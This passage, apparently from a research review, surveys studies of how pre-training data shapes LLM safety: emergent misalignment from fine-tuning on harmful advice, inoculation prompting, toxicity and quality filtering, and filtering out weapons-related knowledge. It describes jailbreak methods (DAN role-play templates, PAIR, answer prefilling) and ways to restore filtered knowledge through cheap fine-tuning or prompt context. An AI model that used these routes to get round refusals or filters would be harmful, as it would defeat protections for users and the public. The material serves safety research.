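Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and sarcastic lines in fan fiction. Another responded to scathing reviews. Much of this text is neither obscene nor hateful, so a toxicity filter would probably leave it in the corpus. A model could still learn from it how people write when they deliberately give bad advice.

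Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched for such text more systematically. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17 to 35 percent of the models' answers to open-ended questions misaligned. They then identified features that could cause misalignment by themselves. Steering with a single feature in Gemma 3 27B brought the rate to 62 percent. Randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect.

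For 23 of these features, the team ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activated the feature. The models' own corpora are not public, so the pages came from a comparable open corpus. The top pages included descriptions of villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and political opinion posts. Pages that activated sarcasm features shared a mocking tone but varied widely in subject, so filtering by subject would miss many of them.

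Vetter and colleagues then tested whether the pages could cause emergent misalignment. They paired each page with a suitable user request and fine-tuned models on 500 or 1,000 of the pairs. At most 4.6 percent of answers were misaligned, and in that case another 32 percent were incoherent. When models were fine-tuned on new requests and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same pages, misalignment reached 10.4 percent with far less incoherence. When the same model was fine-tuned at the same training setting on synthetic pairs based on random pages, misalignment reached only 4.0 percent.

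The subject matter therefore contributed to the effect, but the human-written text alone did not produce it. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic answers may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role. The result comes from fine-tuning a finished chatbot on these pages, so it does not show what the same pages do during pre-training.

### Requesting the bad behaviour during training

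Inoculation prompting reduces the spread by adding to the training examples an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. Developers remove the instruction when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on examples of cheating at tasks and on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three datasets caused emergent misalignment.

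Adding the system message "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost eliminated the broader misalignment in all three cases, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour, including writing insecure code. A similar message that mentioned code but not its flaws did not help.

The odds formula for the mixture account helps explain why. Suppose a malicious programmer hides a flaw in half of all answers, and a competent assistant makes the same mistake in 1% of them. A flawed answer then multiplies the odds that the speaker is malicious by 50. But if the instructions ask for flawed code, both speakers will supply it nearly every time, so a flawed answer barely changes the odds. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child acting rather than bullying.

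A message that calls the assistant evil works slightly differently, because it does not imply that the assistant has innocent motives. Tan and colleagues propose that it makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the message. In effect, the model can learn to be malicious when the message is present without changing its default behavior.

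*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gives evidence that this separation matters. Researchers first trained a model to respond under a persona prompt much as it did by default, then taught it an unwanted behaviour under that prompt. In all nine conditions, the behaviour spread more widely than it did without the first step. An inoculation prompt may therefore work best when it describes a character far from the default assistant.

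Adjusting the training settings is a less promising way to limit the spread of a behaviour. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that when fine-tuning updates the whole model, the spread rises predictably with how well the model learns the behaviour. Common changes to the settings generally could not reduce the spread without also making the model learn the behaviour less well.

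Inoculation does not remove the malicious behaviour either. Tan and colleagues could still elicit it from the insecure-code model with the system message "You write insecure code", which they had not used in training and which contains no instruction to be malicious. A persona or register prompt that resembles the training context closely enough might also elicit the behaviour.

### How far the corpus explains these traits

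There is strong evidence, at least for OLMo, that some hostile traits predate post-training. The same evidence is weaker support for the claim that most of a chatbot's hostile behaviour comes from pre-training, because the methods are better at finding inherited traits than new ones. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from base models and applied them to later versions, a method that cannot reveal a direction that first forms in post-training. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pre-training data, so it was most likely to find features that pre-training text activates.

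Marks and his co-authors raise a related concern about their own theory. Features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features a model learns later. If so, researchers will find mostly inherited features even when the later ones matter just as much.

A trait's early origin also does not show how much the trait depends on the choice of text. OLMo and Apertus were trained on different mixtures of text, and both developed all four traits to some degree, which suggests that the traits do not depend on the details of one corpus. But both corpora were broad, and neither experiment compared a corpus containing hostile speakers with one filtered to remove them. Vetter and colleagues wanted to pre-train models with the pages they had identified filtered out or added, but lacked the computing resources.

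Two studies changed the pre-training text and then tested for emergent misalignment. Askin and colleagues used an artificial language in which every task had two valid answers, one of them labelled misaligned. They trained small models on corpora with different shares of misaligned answers, taught each model to prefer the aligned answers, and then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers in one subject.

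On the easiest task, the misalignment spread to 15 to 18 percent of answers in other subjects, whether misaligned answers made up 32.5 percent or all of the pre-training examples. On the hardest task, the spread rose from about 7 to 15 percent as that share increased. Earlier exposure therefore mattered mainly where the model had learned the task poorly. Even the lowest share of misaligned pre-training answers is far above the few percent of toxic documents in a web corpus. Neither the aligned nor the misaligned answers were harmful in themselves.

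*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used real language and varied how the corpus portrayed AI systems. One model's corpus had extra text about well-behaved AI, and another's had discussion of AI filtered out. All four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets, and no corpus gave consistent protection. The study changed only what the models read about AI, so the corpora still contained many human and fictional villains.

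## Pre-training experiments that remove toxic text

Researchers can test what toxic text contributes to a model by training otherwise identical models with and without it. In these experiments, filtering out toxic text made base models produce less of it but also made them worse at recognising it. After post-training, filtered models were not clearly better than unfiltered ones at refusing harmful requests. Only one team tried a full set of persona prompts, and the prompts rarely worked on any of its models, so the results provide little evidence about filtering.

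### Toxicity filters at five thresholds

In 2023, Longpre and colleagues trained 28 base models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They varied the year of the corpus's web pages, the filter and the mix of sources, one at a time. For the toxicity tests, they removed every C4 document whose Perspective toxicity score was above a threshold. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the documents with the lowest toxicity scores. They then fine-tuned each model on question answering to see how filtering affected abilities unrelated to toxicity.

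| Documents removed, by toxicity score | Share of C4 kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

The models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text and were the worst at identifying toxic text. Models trained with the inverse filter were the best at identifying it on every test set, although that filter removed only 8 percent of the data.

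The fall in toxicity generation may look larger than it was, because Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the corpus and to grade the output. The fall in toxicity identification doesn't have this problem, because the labels in those tests did not come from Perspective. It also persisted after the team fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of toxic text, which should have closed any minor gap. Under the mixture account, filtering could cause this by blurring the model's distinction between hostile speakers and others.

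The toxic documents that Longpre and colleagues removed seem to have contained something useful. A quality filter that kept 73 percent of C4 improved question answering by 1.2 percent, whereas the toxicity filter that kept 76 percent made it 2.0 percent worse. The team suggests that question answering may have suffered simply because the models had less text to learn from, but given the quality filter's result, that is probably not the whole explanation. The team also found that highly toxic documents tend to be longer and better written than the least toxic ones, which is consistent with their being useful.

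### Quality filters raised toxicity generation

The quality filters used the same classifier that Google used for its language models GLaM and PaLM. The classifier gives higher ratings to pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-rated pages made the models write more toxic text. It also improved toxicity identification by about 2 percent and improved average question answering at all four thresholds, by 0.7 to 2.5 percent.

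Removing the highest-rated pages also raised toxicity generation, which would be unexpected if well-written text were more hostile. Longpre and colleagues concluded that a single scale of quality could not explain the results. Both ends of the scale may contain text that makes a model's output milder. Encyclopedic prose is at the top, and the bottom may include dull but inoffensive pages such as product listings and technical notes. The team did not test this explanation.

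The result matters because developers filter heavily for quality. The strictest quality filter in the experiment kept 46 percent of C4. Reflection's quality classifier kept about the same share of the web text it scored for Beam. If a filter that strict has the same effect on a modern corpus, a developer could make a base model more toxic without changing the toxicity filter.

### Removing whole sources

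Longpre and colleagues tested the effect of breadth more directly by sorting the Pile's 22 sources into nine groups and training a separate model without each group. The table shows six of the nine. The middle columns give toxicity rates in percent after toxic and mild openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and after prompts about gender, race and religion.

| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Toxic openings | Mild openings | Gender, race, religion | Overall toxicity generation | Toxicity identification |
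|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.9 | 45.4 | 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Books | 6.9% | 87.4 | 43.5 | 4.0 | −6.2% | −1.3% |
| OpenWeb | 6.9% | 88.0 | 42.1 | 4.3 | −5.2% | −1.5% |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | 87.8 | 46.2 | 4.3 | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Social | 1.2% | 85.4 | 47.2 | 4.7 | +0.4% | +0.1% |
| Code | 19.1% | 87.6 | 46.5 | 4.7 | +0.6% | +0.2% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | 89.0 | 49.4 | 4.8 | +4.2% | −0.4% |

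Every removal narrowed the corpus, but toxicity generation fell in some cases and rose in others. The toxicity of the output therefore depended more on what each source contained than on the number of sources. Books were the most toxic domain in the Pile, and removing them lowered toxicity generation about three times as much as removing Common Crawl, which is almost four times as large.

The Wikipedia result is harder to explain by the number of toxic documents. Removing Wikipedia raised every other source's share of the data by only about 2 percent, but toxicity after mild openings rose from 45.4 to 49.4 percent. Removing code raised the other sources' shares by 24 percent and made little difference to toxicity.

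The mixture account offers an explanation. In this account, a speaker's weight after a prompt depends on how likely that speaker was to write the prompt. A code file is very unlikely to contain the first half of a news sentence, so the programmer who wrote it gets almost no weight after such a prompt. An encyclopedia article could well contain the same words, and the rest of the sentence would be calm. If this account is right, calm text dilutes hostile voices only when it covers similar subjects in a similar register. Adding code or mathematics, in any amount, would not make a hostile continuation of ordinary prose much less likely.

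These differences are small enough to call for caution. The overall scores match the average of the percentage changes on the three tests. For books, about two-thirds of the fall comes from the prompts about gender, race and religion, where the rate fell from 4.6 to 4.0 percent. The margins of error were 0.7 and 0.8 points, so the two ranges overlap. Longpre and colleagues also note that the cost of training kept them from repeating it multiple times, and another run could change the ranking of the sources.

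The OpenWeb result may also reflect overlap between the training data and the test. The sentences in RealToxicityPrompts come from OpenWebText, and the Pile's OpenWeb component is a similar collection of pages linked from Reddit. Removing that component may have taken out many of the pages that the test sentences came from. A model that had never seen those pages would be less likely to reproduce their toxic endings, even if it had learned just as much about hostile speakers in general.

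After toxic openings, the rate stayed between 85 and 89 percent whichever source in the table was missing. The toxic openings may have cancelled the effect of removing a source, or the measure may be too insensitive to show it. The rates are close to those Gehman and colleagues reported for GPT-2, which gave the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25. If Longpre and colleagues counted the same way and all prompts in a set carried equal risk, removing books made single continuations about 6 percent less likely to be toxic after both kinds of opening. A drop of that size in the risk per continuation would barely change a rate near 90 percent.

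Removing books also lowered question-answering performance by 2.7 percent, as much as the strictest toxicity filter did on C4, though books make up only 7 percent of the Pile. Longpre and colleagues recommend keeping as many sources as possible. They suggest using pre-training to build the model's ability to identify toxicity and dealing with unwanted output later, for example through instruction tuning. In support, they cite a 2021 study by Welbl and colleagues, in which using a toxicity classifier reduced toxic output more than filtering the training data did.

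### Training only on the safest documents

Unlike Longpre and colleagues, the SafeLM team turned its models into assistants. *Safety Pretraining*, the team's paper on the 1.7-billion-parameter SafeLM, reports a test of filtering alone. The researchers used two classifiers to score web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and kept the higher score, to miss as little harmful text as possible. They trained one model on the unfiltered text and another only on documents that scored 0.

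The researchers then gave both models the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. To test whether the refusals would last, they also fine-tuned both models on school-level mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning tends to weaken refusals. Afterwards, the unfiltered model complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests and the filtered model with 43.8 percent.

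Keeping only documents that score 0 is a severe filter. Minder and colleagues later scored a corpus with a classifier from the same project, and 77 percent of its documents scored 0. Another 18 percent scored 1 or 2, meaning minimal or mild harm. A score-0 filter would therefore have removed nearly a quarter of the documents, about four-fifths of them for minimal or mild harm. The filtered SafeLM model's training data may have lacked a lot of ordinary discussion of crime, war and illness, as well as hostile text.

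The researchers argue that a model doesn't learn how to respond to unsafe patterns if it has never seen them. Their next experiment partly supports this. They took documents that scored 1 to 3, rewrote them in an educational style, and added them to the safe text. Compliance fell to 33.6 percent. The rewritten documents restored the sensitive subjects but not the original speakers, so the filtered model may have struggled because it knew too little about harmful subjects, not because it lacked practice at imitating hostile people. However, the rewriting also added explanations of why the content was harmful, and these alone may have lowered compliance.

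The mathematics training makes the result harder to interpret. The filtered model may not have learned to refuse as well, or it may have learned equally well and forgotten faster during that training. The 5-point gap between two training runs could also be partly due to chance.

*Safety Pretraining* reports a much more favourable result for base models, whose attack success rate fell from 44 percent with ordinary pre-training to 11 percent with the full SafeLM recipe. That recipe also added rewritten text, refusals, moral lessons and warning tags, so the comparison does not measure the effect of filtering alone.

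### The dispute over an early result

In a May 2026 blog post, Minder and colleagues reported early results from training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with and without the documents that a safety classifier had flagged as harmful. On five sets of adversarial prompts, they found that the filtered model was as safe as the unfiltered one or slightly less safe. Later in the post, they made the stronger claim that "filtering consistently makes models less safe".

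This complicated their larger project of building a well-behaved persona into the model during pre-training. They worried that a prompt could still switch the model to another persona in the corpus. Filtering would be the natural way to make those other personas safe, but it did not seem to work.

A reader commented that the plot had no error bars and asked whether the difference was just noise. The authors added error bars, and the intervals for the filtered and unfiltered models overlapped. They replied that they did not mean to claim the unfiltered model was safer. They now said that the filtered model was not significantly safer, so filtering did not appear to bring any benefit.

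The results support the weaker claim. The unfiltered model's average attack success rate was only about 4.6 percent, so there was little room to measure an improvement. Much of the apparent harm from filtering came from one benchmark, PAP, which rewrites harmful requests in persuasive language. The unfiltered model complied with none of these requests, and the filtered model complied with about 6 percent.

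The team's later paper used 50 prompts for PAP. If the blog post used the same number, 6 percent is three prompts. If the two models were equally robust and gave three harmful responses out of 100 between them, all three would come from the same model about a quarter of the time by chance.

The reader also suggested that the filter might have missed a lot of harmful text. The authors agreed that their small classifier was far from perfect, but they believed it caught a large majority of the toxic text. They added that other studies had also found no safety benefit from filtering for general toxicity, but they considered it clearly useful to remove the knowledge behind a specific dangerous capability.

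### The larger comparison

The full paper, which Minder and colleagues released in August 2026, repeats the comparison with models of up to 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. They again treated documents that scored 3 or above as harmful, and these made up 5.5 percent of the tokens. For the filtered model, they left these documents in the training data but excluded them from the loss, which kept everything else the same. The model therefore never learned to predict them, and because each had its own sequence, it never used them as context for other text. Both models then received the same post-training, in which a tenth of the conversations were about safety.

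The team tested five training recipes: unfiltered, filtered, and three that added moral commentary to some documents. For most of the eight attack benchmarks, they sampled five answers to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if a judge rated any of them harmful. Averaged over the five recipes, plain harmful requests from the AdvBench set succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request up to 12 times, succeeded 45 percent of the time.

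The models with moral commentary resisted attacks better than both the filtered and the unfiltered model. The paper does not repeat the claim that filtering makes models less safe. In the smaller models, all five recipes had average attack success rates between 13.9 and 19.4 percent, so filtering changed the rate by at most 5.5 points.

Changing the post-training data had a much larger effect. The standard post-training answers cited written values in the style of the moral commentary. When the team used the original answers from public datasets instead, the range for the smaller models rose to between 35.1 and 43.7 percent. In the larger models, the attack success rate also dropped sharply once post-training included any safety examples, but fell only modestly further when these made up more than 5 percent of the data.

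The paper's 95 percent confidence intervals reflect how much the results vary between prompts, but not the judge's mistakes or the variation between training runs. Even a gap larger than the intervals could therefore disappear if the team retrained both models.

Filtering may have helped slightly on another test, in which the model had to choose the one course of action out of four that was consistent with a written set of values. The small filtered model chose correctly 30 percent of the time and the small unfiltered model 26 percent, while guessing would give 25 percent. With 678 questions, chance could explain the difference between the models. In the larger models, filtering seems to have changed the assistant's priorities little. When dilemmas forced a choice between values, the filtered and unfiltered models both ranked learning and creativity highest and privacy and freedom lowest.

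Filtering also did not make refusals durable. After the team trained the finished chatbots on 60,000 examples from a chemistry-education dataset, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose in every model, including the filtered one, from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, depending on the recipe. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2 percent for all of them.

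### What the filter removed

Minder and colleagues also checked the classifier by having Claude Opus 4.6 rescore some of the documents it had flagged. Of 975 documents with the most severe score, Claude agreed on 2.7 percent and judged 61 percent to be benign. The classifier's typical mistakes were flagging domain registration records, spam, source code and chemical safety data sheets. Of the documents the classifier had scored 3, Claude gave 85 percent a lower score, which puts them below the threshold for harm.

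More than half of the flagged documents scored 3. If Claude's scores are right, at least three-fifths of the excluded documents should have stayed in, and the harmful ones made up less than 2 percent of the corpus. The 5.5 percent figure therefore probably overstates how much harmful text the classifier found.

The check covered only flagged documents, so it can't show whether the filter missed a lot of harmful text, as the reader suggested. But removing harmless text and missing harmful text would both make the filtered and unfiltered models more alike. The comparison is therefore good evidence that this filter brought little benefit, but much weaker evidence that a more accurate one would also fail.

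The team chose a low threshold because they mainly used the classifier to decide where to add moral commentary. A comment on a harmless page does little damage, so they preferred to flag too many pages rather than too few. A team designing a filtering experiment would have had more reason to avoid flagging harmless pages.

A variant of their method kept the moral commentary but excluded the documents flagged as harmful from the loss, so the model learned to comment on harmful text without learning to write it. This model resisted attacks slightly better than the plain unfiltered one, but worse than the standard version, which learned to predict both the documents and the commentary. Learning to predict the flagged documents thus seems to have helped when commentary accompanied them, though so many of those documents were harmless that the benefit may not have come from hostile text.

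### Base models and finished chatbots

Toxicity filtering reduced harmful output in Longpre and colleagues' base models but had no clear benefit in the two sets of post-trained models. These results are compatible because Longpre and colleagues counted toxic language, while the other teams counted how often a chatbot complied with harmful requests. A model can write a phishing email without using toxic language, so removing toxic text from its corpus gives little reason to expect it to refuse.

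Post-training may also hide a benefit that filtering had in the base model. Chatbots rarely write toxic text by default, so a filtered model and an unfiltered one could look the same until a prompt weakens the assistant persona. The most direct test would be to compare how much toxic text the same filtered model writes before and after post-training, but none of these teams reported that comparison.

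Alternatively, filtering may make hostile speakers less likely but also make post-training less effective, because the model is worse at recognising what it should refuse. The results in *Safety Pretraining* give this explanation some support. But Longpre and colleagues measured identification losses of less than 2 percent when they removed whole sources, which seems too small to explain much of a 5-point rise in compliance. The SafeLM filter was stricter, so it may have affected recognition more, but the researchers did not measure this.

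### Persona prompts

The mixture account predicts that a filtered model will look safer than an unfiltered one after neutral prompts, but will lose much of that advantage once a prompt gives it a hostile voice. Testing this requires persona or register prompts, which most of these experiments lacked. Longpre and colleagues measured toxic text using sentence openings and prompts about gender, race and religion. *Safety Pretraining* tested filtering with standard sets of harmful requests.

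Minder and colleagues made 1,600 persona prompts by combining 16 well-known role-play templates with 100 harmful requests. One template, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), tells the chatbot to play a character without restrictions. If a model answered once as itself and once as the character, the judge scored only the character's answer.

On average across the five recipes, fewer than 1 percent of these prompts succeeded, so no single model's rate can have been above 5 percent. Filtering therefore cannot have changed the rate by more than 5 points, and it probably changed it by much less. Prompts that fail on almost every model can't show which corpus produced the safer model.

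The templates are old and public, and the safety examples in post-training came from datasets that include adversarial prompts, so the models may simply have learned to refuse such prompts. Small models may also play the character too badly to give useful instructions, and the judge counted incoherent answers as safe.

PAIR succeeded far more often. Its attacking model began with three strategies: role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. The reported success rate combines all three, so it does not show how often role-play worked.

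Even if the role-play prompts had been more successful, the test would have missed many effects of a persona shift, because the judge scored responses only on whether they gave practical help with a harmful goal. A character who insulted the user and then declined to help would have counted as safe. None of these experiments compared filtered and unfiltered models on personas like those that made ChatGPT abusive in 2023, or on requests that change only the register.

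## Pre-training experiments that remove dangerous knowledge

Filtering has worked better against dangerous knowledge than against toxic text. Several teams have trained models without most of the text on a chosen subject. These models knew much less about the subject but kept nearly all their other abilities. A model can still gain that knowledge from further training, from the prompt, or by inferring it from text the filter left in the corpus.

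### Willingness and knowledge

A model can give practical help with a harmful goal only if it complies with the request and has learned the relevant facts. A persona prompt can make the model comply, as it did in Lu and colleagues' tests, and can change its tone, but it can't supply facts the model never learned.

In the mixture account, a prompt changes how much weight each speaker gets, but the same network generates every speaker's text. A villainous chemist can therefore use only the chemistry that the network has learned. If the network never learned a procedure, the villain may agree to explain it but give invented steps. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, applies this reasoning to jailbreaks, arguing that a model that has not learned how to make a bomb is unlikely to help an attacker, even if it never refuses.

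### A filter for biological weapons knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind the blog post, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They wanted models that anyone could download without gaining knowledge useful for biological weapons. As a safer stand-in for that knowledge, they used the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless biology.

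Their filter had two stages. In the first, a language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the target subject to produce a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus. The other 8.4 percent could go to a second stage, where a small classifier decided which to remove. For example, a leaflet about covering coughs might contain two listed terms, but the classifier should keep it. The most demanding version of the filter added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

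The blocklist alone caught 98 percent of the target documents in a test that included ordinary web pages, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were targets. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites these figures as evidence that good labels are hard to obtain at scale. It instead favours confining the unwanted knowledge to a set of parameters that developers can later delete.

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining with a high share of scientific papers. A model could score 46 percent on the benchmark by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. As a second measure, they had the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. Random guessing gives 25 percent on both measures.

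| Filter in pre-training | Filter in midtraining | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

All three filters reduced scores on the second measure to about chance. On multiple-choice questions, they removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, possibly because the models could still rule out implausible answers. The average score on four general-ability benchmarks barely fell with the blocklist alone and rose with the other two filters. Most of that rise came from a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so the rise is weak evidence that filtering makes a model more capable.

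### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared six ways of detecting harmful documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but running it on a whole corpus would have cost too much. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.94.

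Those scores came from artificial documents and poorly predicted performance on real ones. When the team had Claude recheck what the small model had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions, and filtering with the small model alone worked better. Chen and colleagues suggest that labelled examples may convey a subtle definition of harm better than instructions do.

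With the chosen filter, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7 ± 0.4 percent to 30.8 ± 0.4 percent. The team describes this as a 33 percent reduction, because the model's advantage over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores for prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge did not fall significantly.

The filter therefore left two-thirds of the measured advantage in place. Some of what remained may have been skill at guessing, since Chen and colleagues do not describe removing questions that a model can answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model also knew little, so the experiment does not show how much the same filter would reduce the knowledge of a much stronger model.

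### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A newspaper article about a football club might contain two sentences on a player's knee surgery. A document filter must keep or discard the whole article, whereas a token filter can remove just the medical words. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) point out that a model can learn a subject from many such fragments. For example, GPT-2 learned basic French from a corpus of English documents in which French appeared only in short snippets.

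Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, again using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They labeled tokens with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Wang and colleagues used to find the toxic persona feature. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it weakly activated one and was next to a token already marked. This let the label spread from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter". They then trained a classifier that needed less compute on these labels and used it to label the corpus.

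The experiments tested two ways of using the result. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Removal makes some sentences incoherent, but masking lets the model learn something about medical words from the text around them.

Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, this was about one seven-thousandth of the computation used with token removal and about one-thirtieth with document filtering.

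The 7,000-fold figure measures wasted training, not how much less the model knew. In models trained with a compute-optimal amount of text, computation grows roughly with the square of the parameter count, so the range of model sizes covers a factor of only about 870 in computation. The estimate therefore seems to rely on extending the trend to models smaller than any in that range, which makes it less precise than it sounds.

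The filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams, but showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. On common health questions from the public, the token-filtered models answered correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". These chatbots were willing to answer and wrote in the right register, but they lacked the medical knowledge to answer correctly.

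Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) likewise found that document filtering scaled well from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models learn more about the subject from unfiltered text, so filtering makes a bigger difference. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

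### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Models trained without toxic text were worse at recognising it, which raised the concern that they would also be harder to teach to refuse. Rathi and Radford tested whether removing medical text makes refusal harder to teach. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chatbots to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

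The model with medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, but did not refuse noticeably more ordinary questions. The loss-masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model had an easier task because it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. As evidence, they found that filtered models could still separate medical text from other text but were worse than the unfiltered model at separating neurology from infectious disease. A model can't use this shortcut for toxicity, because most words in an insult also appear in harmless text and so remain familiar after filtering.

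The finding also means that developers may have difficulty training a filtered model to refuse only the dangerous part of a subject, though they can train it to refuse the whole subject.

### Restoring the knowledge by further training

Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this for 10,000 steps with 305 million tokens of scientific papers, including the papers used to write the benchmark's questions. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. For comparison, the team tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes the unwanted subject. Fine-tuning quickly removed the effect of circuit breaking, even when the training text was unrelated Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning the filtered models on those articles did not improve their scores.

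Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a fine-tuning run of that size costs about $50 in computing. The text may cost more. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble.

Maiwald and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker already has the data left out of training. They trained models on protein sequences, excluding those from viruses, and found that larger models lost more performance on viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored that performance for at most $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

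Filtering appears even more fragile in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which removed the most medical fifth of a web corpus. A filtered model with 1 billion parameters needed to train on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Token filtering raised this to 230,000 tokens. When the researchers also trained the model at intervals to predict medical text badly, it needed 2.1 million.

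A hundred thousand tokens, roughly the length of a novel, is too little text to teach much medicine. The model may mostly have relearned how medical papers sound, because a prediction score improves with the right phrasing as well as the right facts. This would help explain why O'Brien and colleagues, who tested answers to questions, found filtering so much more durable. The explanation is tentative because the studies also differ in subject, model size and filter. If it is right, a model can relearn a register with very little training but needs more to relearn facts.

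### Supplying the information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use facts supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers about the target subject. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

Filtering is therefore much less effective for a chatbot that can search the web. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked against both fine-tuning and an abstract in the prompt.

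Prompts that contained less information did not bring the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues tried 16 sample questions with answers, and separately a string of text that a computer search had found to elicit correct answers. Under both attacks, the filtered models still showed less of the removed knowledge than the unfiltered one. None of the knowledge-filtering experiments used personas, so these attacks are the closest tests to a persona prompt. The claim that a persona cannot restore a missing fact rests on these results and on the argument that one network writes every character.

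### Inferring what the filter removed

A filter can delete every statement of a fact and still leave enough harmless details to work it out. Suppose someone removes every sentence that identifies "City X" but keeps a table showing that it is about 340 km from London and 880 km from Berlin. Circles with those radii around the two cities cross at two points, one in the North Sea and the other at Paris, so City X must be Paris.

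Language models can do something similar without being shown the clues together. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without seeing any distances in its prompt or writing out its reasoning.

The model already knew about Paris from pre-training, so the researchers had hidden only the link between the city and its label. If a filter had removed Paris from the corpus, the model could have used the distances to locate an unnamed point in northern France, but not to infer the city's mayor or telephone code. Facts that follow from others are easier to rebuild, and some technical steps, like the telephone code, are hard to infer from other facts.

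Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested whether a model trained on a safe corpus can give unsafe answers. They invented a medical world in which compounds, alone or in pairs, cause good or bad outcomes. The corpus described each link in both directions. A forward statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" counted as safe even when the outcome was bad, because patients need warnings. Only a reverse statement, which starts from a harmful outcome and names a drug that causes it, counted as unsafe.

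They pre-trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of this corpus, then taught each model to refuse requests for ways to cause harm. All the models refused plain requests. They then tried two attacks on the models, writing the start of the model's answer and fine-tuning the model on a harmless task.

Removing every unsafe statement did not prevent unsafe answers. The first attack still succeeded 30.6 percent of the time and the second 43.2 percent. The models had learned from warnings that drug B causes heart failure, and from safe outcomes how to reverse such a statement, so they could combine the two to produce the forbidden answer. When the unsafe statements were rewritten as descriptions of dangerous behaviour instead of deleted, the attacks succeeded 43.0 and 62.0 percent of the time.

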